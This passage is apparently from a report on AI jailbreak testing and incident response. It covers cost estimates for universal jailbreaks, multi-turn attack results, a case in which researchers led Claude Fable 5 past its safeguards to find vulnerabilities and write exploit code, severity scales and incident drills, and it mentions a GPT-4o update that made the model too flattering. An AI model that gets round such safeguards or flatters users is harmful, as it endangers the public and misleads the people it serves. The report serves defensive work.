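The rule of three applies only if every trial has the same chance of success. This is true of random draws, but a person usually learns from failed attempts, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

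An estimate of how many tries an attack takes can be correct for one kind of attacker and far too high for another. For example, a four-digit combination lock has 10,000 possible codes. A tester who makes 1,000 random guesses will probably fail, and can then correctly conclude that a random guesser needs at least 333 tries on average. But if the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, someone who listens can solve the digits one at a time, in at most 40 tries.

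Safeguards can reveal that an attack is making progress, for instance when a refusal turns into a partial answer. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them across so many variants and requests would have cost too much, so its Minimal Standard for Safeguards covers only fixed attacks. Failing the standard is strong evidence of weak safeguards, since other developers already block these attacks, but passing it shows much less about how well safeguards work.

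The red teamer's earlier experience with other systems helped a great deal, even without adaptation during the test. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided variants were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

Cisco compared single prompts with longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5. Repetition could explain some of this, because ten independent tries at 2.74% would succeed at least once about 24% of the time. The two tests probably differed in other ways as well. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted the conversations better than the single prompts, which would be odd if the conversations had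 only given attackers extra chances. The figures show that single-prompt tests can badly underestimate exposure, but they don't isolate the effect of attackers adapting.

A developer can show this effect more directly by reporting resistance at several levels of effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does something similar by scoring how well the model resists attackers who adapt during a conversation, as the attackers' budget grows. That test leaves out the classifiers and other safeguards around the model, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of breaking the whole product.

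### Checking the method against GPT-5.5

Experts had also attacked GPT-5.5, so comparing their results with FAR.AI's is one way to check how much a null result means. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 29 June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain with either search. Two months earlier, The Decoder had reported that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for cyber requests in six hours.

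FAR.AI didn't publish a price for GPT-5.5, but the same null result would suggest about $14,200. AISI's jailbreak took six hours, so it would have cost that much only if each hour cost almost $2,400. Even a small team of well-paid specialists would probably cost less, not counting the years they had spent acquiring their skills.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. FAR.AI sent only fixed attacks through ordinary chat requests, and it may have tested a stronger system than the one AISI broke, because OpenAI had updated its safeguards in the meantime.

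The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were closer together in time. Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those attacks, but AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI tested the model the week after OpenAI published the card and found nothing. Its search may be poor at finding the kind of jailbreak that experts find. If so, more random trials would raise the lower bound without making the estimate much more realistic.

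For each model, it would help to report both what it costs an unskilled attacker with automated tools to bypass the safeguards and how many hours a skilled team needs.

### From a price to a risk

Estimating harm from a jailbreak's price still requires something like the uplift model. The novices in the safety case have up to $30,000, so they could afford a jailbreak for even the two strongest models if the price were at FAR.AI's lower bound. The true price may be much higher, but showing that it exceeds $30,000 would take about $90,000 of failed random trials per model. The novices would also need the tools and enough time.

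The price covers only finding a jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, the risk depends on how many people see it and how long it keeps working.

The price also leaves out jailbreaks that aren't universal. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged narrow jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to shut down access to the model. A narrow jailbreak could give an attacker the one thing they needed even if it failed FAR.AI's 75% test.

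The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a rating for cyber jailbreaks that covers some factors a price leaves out. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the draft scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The gain in capability limits the overall rating, so a cheap jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the draft before then.

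## Detecting, containing and repairing a bypass

A developer can plan its response to a bypass before anyone finds one. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts cybersecurity's incident-handling methods to AI models that a developer hosts. It starts with preparation, because staff will lose hours if they first have to work out who may restrict a model. Handling a single bypass then takes six stages.

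| Stage | What starts it | Who acts | What to measure | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | An alarm, an odd pattern of use or an outsider's report | Monitoring staff | Time from first working use to first alert | Attackers spread out their requests; staff stop trusting the alarms |
| Triage | The alert | Security analysts and subject experts | Time to a severity rating; how often it later changes | Analysts dismiss a real bypass or can't agree how bad it is |
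| Containment | A rating above an agreed level | A duty manager or an automatic rule | Time until the measure takes effect; accounts that still have access | Attackers come back through other accounts |
| Repair | Enough examples to reproduce the bypass | Engineers who train the classifiers and the model | Time until the fix is live on every product | The fix covers only those examples |
| Retest | A finished fix | Testers who didn't build it | Success rate of unseen variants; harmless requests blocked | Testers reuse the training examples |
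| Restored service | A passed retest | A named executive, sometimes a government | Time until users regain access; whether the bypass returns | Commercial pressure brings the model back too early |

### Noticing a bypass and judging it

Under its safeguards plan for its most protected models in 2025, Anthropic used classifiers to check exchanges in real time and ran more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. An offline classifier can take longer over each exchange because no user is waiting, but by the time it finds a bypass, the attacker already has the answer.

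Developers can also learn of a bypass from users, outside researchers, news reports or their own repeated tests of the live model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend using all of these, partly because patient attackers can space out their requests so that nobody connects them.

False alarms are a serious problem even with an accurate classifier. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and ten of them involve a working bypass. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 84 hours of work a day. Analysts who see more than a hundred false alarms for every real bypass may come to assume that the next alert is false too.

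Analysts doing triage sort alerts into real incidents, false alarms and authorised activity, such as a red-team exercise, which can look exactly like an attack. They then rank the real incidents by expected harm and escalate serious cases to someone with the authority to restrict the model.

### How long the bypass works

The exposure window is how long a bypass works. It is roughly the time to detect the bypass plus the time to stop it, either by repairing the safeguard or by containment that shuts out every attacker.

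Suppose a developer takes ten days to detect a bypass and two days to repair it, and does not contain it before the repair. The developer can afford either better monitoring, which would cut detection to one day, or more engineers, who would cut repair to one day. The last column assumes that 20 more people start using the bypass each day and that all of them continue until it stops working.

| | Detection | Repair | Exposure window | Total days of use by all attackers |
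| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 10 days | 2 days | 12 days | 1,440 |
| Faster repair | 10 days | 1 day | 11 days | 1,210 |
| Faster detection | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 90 |

Faster detection shortens the window by 75%, compared with 8% for faster repair. The difference is larger for use of the bypass, which falls by 94% with faster detection and 16% with faster repair, because a spreading bypass has the most users in its last days. The comparison is a little unfair, since faster detection saves nine days and faster repair saves one, but even an instant repair would save this developer only two days.

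When the finder reports a bypass straight away, detection takes almost no time, so the developer gains more from faster triage and repair than from faster detection.

Containment also makes a slow repair less harmful. If the developer can switch off the affected feature two hours after detecting a bypass, attackers can no longer use the bypass after that, and a two-day repair mostly inconveniences honest users. Engineers then have time to test their fix properly.

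A developer can easily underestimate the window. It knows when it received the first alert, but to find the first working use it has to search old logs for the same technique, and it can't find uses that predate those logs. Starting the clock at the alert would make all three windows in the example look only one or two days long. Averages can also mislead, because they leave out bypasses the developer hasn't noticed. A developer that has closed nine bypasses in three days each, while a tenth has gone unnoticed for 200 days, will report an average of three days.

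### Containment, from one account to full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions a developer can place on a released model "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups. The table adds a typical use and weakness for each.

| Group | Measures | Useful when | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Block certain people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list | The attackers are few and known | Attackers open new accounts or steal approved ones |
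| Frequency | Cap prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | The attack needs volume | One answer may be enough |
| Capabilities and features | Shorten the text a model can handle, reset sessions, stop customer fine-tuning, filter outputs, train away a dangerous skill, limit autonomy | The bypass depends on one feature | Honest users lose the feature too |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer narrower models, cut off tools and web browsing | The danger lies in one kind of application | The developer has to know what its customers are doing |
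| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | The bypass is widespread and has no quick fix | Services built on the model stop working |

Developers can combine these measures. In one example from the paper, a developer finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer keeps the model available to an approved list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. This is much less disruptive than a shutdown, but it only works if the older model is less dangerous and doesn't have the same weakness.

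Limiting access to an approved list of customers can also fail. In another scenario from the paper, users of a leaked rival model overwhelm a company's filters. The company decides against keeping access for trusted customers, because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

Shutting down a model gets harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, both over bad outputs, before either was built into many other products. A hospital that has built a service on a model may need an older model, ordinary software or human staff to take over if the model goes offline. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange such fallbacks beforehand. They also suggest exempting emergencies from the uptime guarantees in service contracts, so that a developer doesn't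 face penalties for keeping a dangerous model offline.

How fast a developer can respond also depends on who has the authority to act. Toyota let any worker on its production line stop the line by pulling a cord, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers consider sharing authority in a similar way. In their hypothetical emergency, the head of the security team shuts down a model at five in the morning while the executives are asleep, because the written plan allows it. Automatic shutdowns are faster still, but each false alarm then interrupts the service.

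### Why a repair needs new attacks and harmless requests

The easiest way to repair a classifier is to train it on examples of the bypass, but the new classifier may still miss the same method in different wording. Suppose a developer collects 200 examples, all from the same attackers using the same wording, then trains on 150 and tests on the other 50. The new classifier blocks 49 of the 50, or 98%. A red team then writes 100 variations, and 40 of them work. The first test missed this weakness because its examples used the same wording as the training examples.

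Testers should try attack variants that the engineers never saw. They should also rerun older attacks, because retraining can reopen a gap that an earlier repair closed.

Testers also need harmless requests, because even a small rise in false positives affects many people. On a service with ten million requests a day, a rise from 0.05% to 0.15% would block another 10,000 legitimate ones daily. Users would complain, and the developer might then loosen the classifier until the bypass worked again.

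Peng, Michael and colleagues studied fast repairs in *Rapid Response* (2024). They used a language model to turn a few observed jailbreaks into many similar ones, which they called proliferation, and then adapted defences to the enlarged set. Their strongest method fine-tuned an input classifier. After one example of each attack strategy, it reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks that differed from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

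The attacks in that study are now old, so its exact figures are of little use for judging current systems, but the idea is still relevant. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes that a developer retrains on new jailbreaks every 24 hours. In AI Frontiers in August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, disputed Google's view that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. They wrote that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both views may be right, because blocking a known class quickly doesn't make a model robust to the next one.

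The retest also has to cover the version that users will get, which AISI was unable to check for GPT-5.5.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented public case of a developer recovering from a reported bypass is unusual because a government took the model off the market. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity.

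Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a commentator's newsletter, Amazon's chief executive phoned the US Treasury Secretary and other officials about it on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted officials that day or the next. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, but it also sells competing ones.

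At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

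Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it maintained that other public models could find them without any bypass. The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the order. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes White House adviser David Sacks as saying that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused." A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard earlier of a national security threat. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. It is therefore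 unclear how much chance Anthropic had to contain the bypass itself.

Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little of what was in Amazon's report. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself, with a flagship product at stake. It also covers only what Amazon's researchers found, and someone who kept using the technique might have found more. Anthropic answers that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

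Anthropic responded to the bypass by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but it doesn't say how many more, and it gives no success rate for variants of the technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* objects that a classifier tuned to one known technique does nothing against undiscovered ones. That may be too strong, since such training sometimes helps block related attacks, but only a test on unseen variants could show how much it does so here.

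The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." This assessment is reassuring about Fable 5's protection in general, but we can learn little from it about what the repair added, because the old safeguards got the same praise.

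The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Several different clocks were running during this time:

- **Exposure.** If the technique worked from launch, it was usable for about three days, from the release on 9 June until the suspension on 12 June.
- **Government decision.** The order was in force for 18 days.
- **Repair.** Anthropic trained the classifier at some point between the report and 30 June, but its account doesn't say when it was ready. If work began with the order, the repair took 18 days at most and perhaps far less.
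- **Return to service.** Users regained access the day after the controls ended.

The 18-day wait was probably at least partly about who should have access and on what terms, not just about the repair. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove puts their number at over 100, including federal agencies. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a better classifier for Fable 5 can hardly explain that decision. Dates for the finished fix and for CAISI's test would have shown how long the model stayed offline after it was ready.

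### How outsiders report a jailbreak

Most people who find a jailbreak have nobody to report it to, unlike Amazon's chief executive, who could phone a cabinet member. In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report one.

Both companies run bounty programmes for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their findings against criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they have been resolved. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

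After the suspension, Anthropic opened a different channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It doesn't pay, but anyone can use it without signing such an agreement. They can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should help it learn of a bypass sooner when outsiders find it first.

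Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google instead relies on buttons in its products that let users mark an answer as unsafe, but users can't describe the method that produced it and get no acknowledgement. Barton-Cooper reports that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience, but if nobody reads a report, the exposure window stays open however quickly engineers could fix the flaw.

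Some secrecy is justified because publishing a jailbreak before the repair is ready lets many more people use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and want agreements that keep prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. Both look for jailbreaks, so they have an interest in easier rules, but the restrictive terms they quote are the companies' own.

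They also propose an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each model takes to fix. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre, although developers don't have to respond.

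Developers can warn each other through an agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that signed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the companies use the agreement.

Developers differ in what they promise to tell governments. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google aimed to share information when a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A single bypass might not meet that threshold. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic went further and promised to notify government counterparts quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing.

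### Rating how serious it is

In response to the Fable 5 dispute, CNAS proposes that the US government judge each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Universality:** whether it works for one prompt, for many in one domain, or across several domains.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting content is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
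- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

On these axes, Amazon's technique would probably score low on universality. Its diffusion is harder to judge, because several companies contacted officials and it isn't public whether they had all found the same thing. Most of the dispute was about unlocks. CNAS also wants officials to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, and test it on other companies' models before choosing a response. Officials, rather than Anthropic, would then have made the comparison with other models.

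After the suspension, Anthropic published its own draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks only. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily it can be discovered, then add the scores. They can raise the result, for example if no quick fix exists or the jailbreak could be combined with another, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating stays at CJS-0.

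If Anthropic's tests of other models are right and complete, Amazon's technique would get that rating. However, Anthropic drafted the scale with partners just after arguing that the bypass was minor. The rule is still defensible, since attackers have little reason to use a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools.

The same rule makes a bypass's severity depend on what other tools and models can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model discover the flaw before anyone else could. Today it would rate zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. That makes sense for a flaw that defenders know about, but the rule is more worrying if two developers have equally capable models with the same bypass. Each could rate its own bypass at zero because the other model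 is available, and neither would have an urgent reason to fix it.

An older formula from the bounty programme 0DIN avoids this problem but creates another. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects that the jailbreak affects, and fidelity measures the quality of the output. A jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula has no term for how much an attacker gains over existing tools, so a widespread jailbreak that produces freely available information can score higher than a narrow one that produces something new and dangerous.

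The Frontier Model Forum's draft jailbreak rating is the nearest thing to an industry standard, and its four components closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that a jailbreak gets the top mark for scope if it works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without a redesign. The top mark for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. Like Anthropic's draft, the Forum's draft covers only cyber jailbreaks, so a biological jailbreak would need a different scale.

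A severity rating shortens the exposure window only if someone has to act on it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. CNAS suggests escalating from a patch to identity checks and finally to cutting off public access, and helping the likely targets of an attack. Neither sets a deadline for completing a repair. A developer could set deadlines for each severity level, such as containment within four hours and a retested fix within three days for a critical jailbreak. Outsiders could then check whether the developer met them.

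## Incident drills

A developer that promises to contain a critical jailbreak within four hours won't know whether it can until its staff try. It can find out before a real bypass by holding an incident drill, which rehearses the response to a simulated safeguard failure. Simple drills mainly show whether the written plan makes sense, while more elaborate ones also show whether people and software do what the plan assumes.

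### From a thought experiment to a live test

The quickest drill is the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and work backwards to the causes. A developer might ask ten employees to suppose that a jailbreak of its model has been circulating for five weeks, and to explain how that happened. People who wouldn't criticise a colleague's plan are often willing to explain why it failed when they are asked to assume that it did. The exercise takes an afternoon, but someone still has to check the guesses it produces.

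In 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a hypothetical terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper explains that the group set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, because some AI laws use similar figures. The group expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a hosted model with poor safeguards. It hopes to help prevent the first attack or, failing that, to inform the debate afterwards so that there isn't a second. A developer could turn the hosted-model case into a drill. The open-weight case would need a different drill, focused on warning other people, because nobody can recall the released copies.

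The next form is the tabletop exercise. NIST's guidance on rehearsing computer emergencies, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), describes it as a discussion in which staff talk through their roles and responses. A facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions, while a data collector records what happens. A session typically lasts two to eight hours and takes at least a month to plan, or three months if it is large. Senior managers and operational staff should start with separate sessions, because they have different responsibilities, and then hold a joint one to check that they can work together.

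In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute tabletop role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Google bases its role-plays, called the Wheel of Misfortune, on real incidents in its own services, according to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*. Those incidents are technical failures, but an AI developer could build role-plays from past jailbreaks of its own systems and compare participants' decisions with what staff did at the time.

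The weakness of a tabletop exercise is that staff only describe what they would do. A manager can easily say she would switch off a feature, but in a functional exercise she has to do it in a simulated version of the working environment, and may discover that her account doesn't have permission. For a misuse drill, the simulation could be a copy of the service with artificial users, while staff use their normal phones, alert system and log-search tools.

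Grance and colleagues distinguish exercises, which rehearse a plan, from tests, which measure whether a system works in conditions as close as possible to normal operation. One of their example tests is whether a chain of phone calls reaches everyone within a set time. An AI developer could similarly measure how long it takes to return every product to an earlier version of a model.

The most realistic drill is an unannounced live test, in which planners stage a bypass of the safeguards on the real service and staff believe the attack is real. It can test conditions that scheduled exercises usually miss, such as an attack at night or on a weekend. A 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the hours in a week, and a drill held then tests the company when it is best prepared to respond. But staff who believe the attack is real may cut off customers or alert the government, so a few people have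 to know about the test and be able to stop it at any time. Frequent tests may also lead staff to assume that the next real alert is a drill.

It makes sense to work up to live tests gradually. A developer that starts with an unannounced live test might learn only that nobody has read the plan, which a much cheaper tabletop exercise would have revealed. Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types* explains the seven types of exercise recognised by the US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, which emergency services use. Some are discussions, such as seminars and tabletops, and others are operations. The programme uses "drill" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a test of a single operation. Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* describes a multi-year series of increasingly complex exercises, each building on the last.

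### An illustrative drill, hour by hour

This example drill uses an invented developer and invented numbers. It is a functional exercise on a copy of the service. Staff know it will happen on Saturday but don't know the scenario. The planners have filled the copy's logs with two weeks of artificial traffic, including activity from 14 accounts that use a bypass. The bypass is a harmless code phrase that makes the copy return placeholder text, so nobody handles dangerous material.

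| Time | Event | Expected decision | Who has authority | Measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | An outside researcher reports a universal jailbreak for biology | Reply, reproduce it, rate its severity and call the incident commander | Duty analyst | Time to a human reply; time to a severity rating |
| 10:00 | Logs show that accounts have used it for nine days | Save the logs, switch off the feature that the bypass needs and suspend the accounts | Incident commander | Time until the feature is off on every product; how many of the 14 accounts staff find |
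| 12:00 | The first fix, a new classifier, stops the bypass but blocks a hospital's ordinary requests | Withdraw the classifier and keep the feature off | Incident commander | Harmless requests blocked; time to withdrawal |
| 14:00 | A variant appears that doesn't need the feature | Send biology requests from unvetted users to an older model that resists the variant | A named executive, or a deputy | Time until the switch takes effect; success rate of unseen variants |
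| 15:00 | A regulator calls | Give confirmed facts, admit what is unknown and agree when to speak next | Head of government relations | Time to reach that person; statements that the logs contradict |
| 17:00 | A second fix is ready and the sales team wants normal service back | Restore service only if the fix passes an independent retest | The same executive or deputy | Whether the executive saw the results before deciding |

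At 10:00, switching off the feature should come before searching for the accounts, because it stops all 14 at once. Finding every account could take hours, and a single search may miss some.

The noon event is designed to tempt the commander into a mistake. Suppose the service gets 10,000 legitimate biology requests an hour and normally blocks 20 of them, but the new classifier blocks 400. The hospital complains, and the head of product wants the old service back. A tired commander might withdraw the classifier and switch the feature on again, which would satisfy the hospital but reopen the bypass. Keeping the classifier would be a smaller mistake, because it adds little protection against this bypass while the feature is off and wrongly blocks an extra 380 requests an hour.

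The 14:00 variant gets past the original containment. It is one of several the planners have prepared, and they announce it only if the retest team hasn't already found it. The next containment measure affects every unvetted biology user, so under the plan only an executive can order it. The planners can make the drill harder by saying that the executive is unreachable. If the deputy doesn't know she is allowed to decide, staff will probably lose more time here than on any technical step.

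The regulator's call tests whether the company knows what it has established so far. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that have signed must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include a timeline and the chain of events, which are much easier to write if someone has kept notes since 09:00. Those notes should also record what officials ask for, because accounts of the conversations before the Fable 5 suspension still conflict on that point.

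US agencies have published a check that is useful for the decision at 17:00. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that these include holding drills beforehand and, before a restart, verifying that monitoring and shutdown controls work and would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A developer recovering from misuse could likewise replay the 14 accounts' requests and the variants against the repaired system.

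### Measuring performance

Grance and colleagues recommend writing the evaluation criteria before the exercise so that the data collector knows what to record. In the invented drill, the planners might require a human reply within 30 minutes, a severity rating within an hour and containment within two hours. Without such targets, participants tend to call the drill a success because everyone worked hard.

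Drills should measure more than speed. An analyst who rates every report as critical will always be fast, so some drills should include a false report or a trivial jailbreak, and planners should score whether the analyst rated it correctly. Staff can stop any bypass in minutes by shutting down the whole service, so the containment score has to include how many legitimate users lost access and for how long.

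The hypothetical drill also measures only part of the exposure window, because it starts with an outside report, so the monitoring team doesn't have to detect the problem itself. To rehearse detection, the planners would have to run the fake accounts for several days before the exercise and hold back the researcher's email until monitoring staff raise an alert or a deadline passes.

One drill gives at best a rough estimate of how much misuse staff would detect. If staff find 11 of the 14 planted accounts, they have found 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 95%. That interval assumes the 14 are a random sample of accounts that misuse the model, which they aren't, because planners can only plant the kinds of misuse they have thought of. Counting how many faults staff repair afterwards is less ambitious and probably more useful.

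Repeating a drill lets planners check for progress, but staff remember the scenario. If containing the same bypass takes two hours in March and 40 minutes in September, staff may have got better at containing bypasses in general or only at containing that one. Planners can change the bypass, the day and the people on duty while still timing the same steps.

After an exercise, participants discuss what went well and what didn't, and the organisers write an after-action report. In the Homeland Security programme, FEMA, the US emergency management agency, pairs this report with an improvement plan that lists corrective actions. Fire Engineering adds that organisers track each action until someone has completed it. An AI developer could require a named owner and a date for every fault, then repeat the failed step without waiting for the next full exercise. If the commander's account lacked permission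 to switch off the feature, someone could grant it on Monday and the commander could try again on Tuesday.

Drills should also cover automatic responses. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and AI agent failures could develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (2026). If an attacker's program can collect all the answers it needs in ten minutes, cutting the human response time from two hours to one makes no difference. The developer needs a rule that automatically restricts the account or feature, and the drill should measure how often that rule acts correctly.

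### What AI developers say they rehearse

Developers' published policies used to contain little about how they would respond to incidents. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that all three lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic had committed to developing internal procedures for severe jailbreaks but gave no further details.

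The best public information on drills comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In July 2025, the institute asked each company which of five emergency capabilities it had in place (Future of Life Institute, 2025). xAI and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, ticked items on the list, while OpenAI wrote its own answer.

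| Capability | Zhipu AI | xAI | OpenAI's own description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Yes | Yes | Can do so, and did once in the past year; gives no time |
| Tighten safeguards or restrict features worldwide, tested in the past year | Yes | Yes | Can do so; mentions no test |
| At least one full live drill in the past year | Not ticked | Not ticked | Not mentioned |
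| Written plan with a trigger, a named commander and a round-the-clock rota | Yes | Not ticked | Formal plans for key areas, with response leads and on-call staff |
| Round-the-clock contacts with government for each kind of risk | Yes | Not ticked | Not mentioned |

None of the three companies said it had held a full live drill. By November, according to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai had changed its answer to say that it had done everything on the list, including at least one such drill. Z.ai didn't describe the scenario in that answer, so outsiders can't tell whether the drill involved misuse. It also didn't report how long staff took or what went wrong. OpenAI's and xAI's answers contain no drill results either.

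OpenAI has used its rollback once, in a real incident, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. This is better evidence than a checklist entry because OpenAI had to use the mechanism on a product with real users. It is weaker evidence about misuse because nobody was attacking the model, and the previous version was a known remedy since the fault came with the update. A jailbreak may work just as well on the previous version.

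xAI's answers also show how much depends on staffing. It reported two technical safety teams, one with three full-time staff and the other with one. Keeping a single person on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before holidays or illness. Employees from other teams could share the rota, but they would need training to judge a biology jailbreak at three in the morning, which is something a drill could check.

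Some of these companies would probably have struggled with the regulator's call as well. In the same survey, OpenAI and xAI said they had no written policy requiring them to notify outside authorities if tests showed a model exceeding their own limit for unacceptable risk. Zhipu AI said it had one. The question covered only test results, so a company without such a policy might still have a procedure for incidents. But by November, the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

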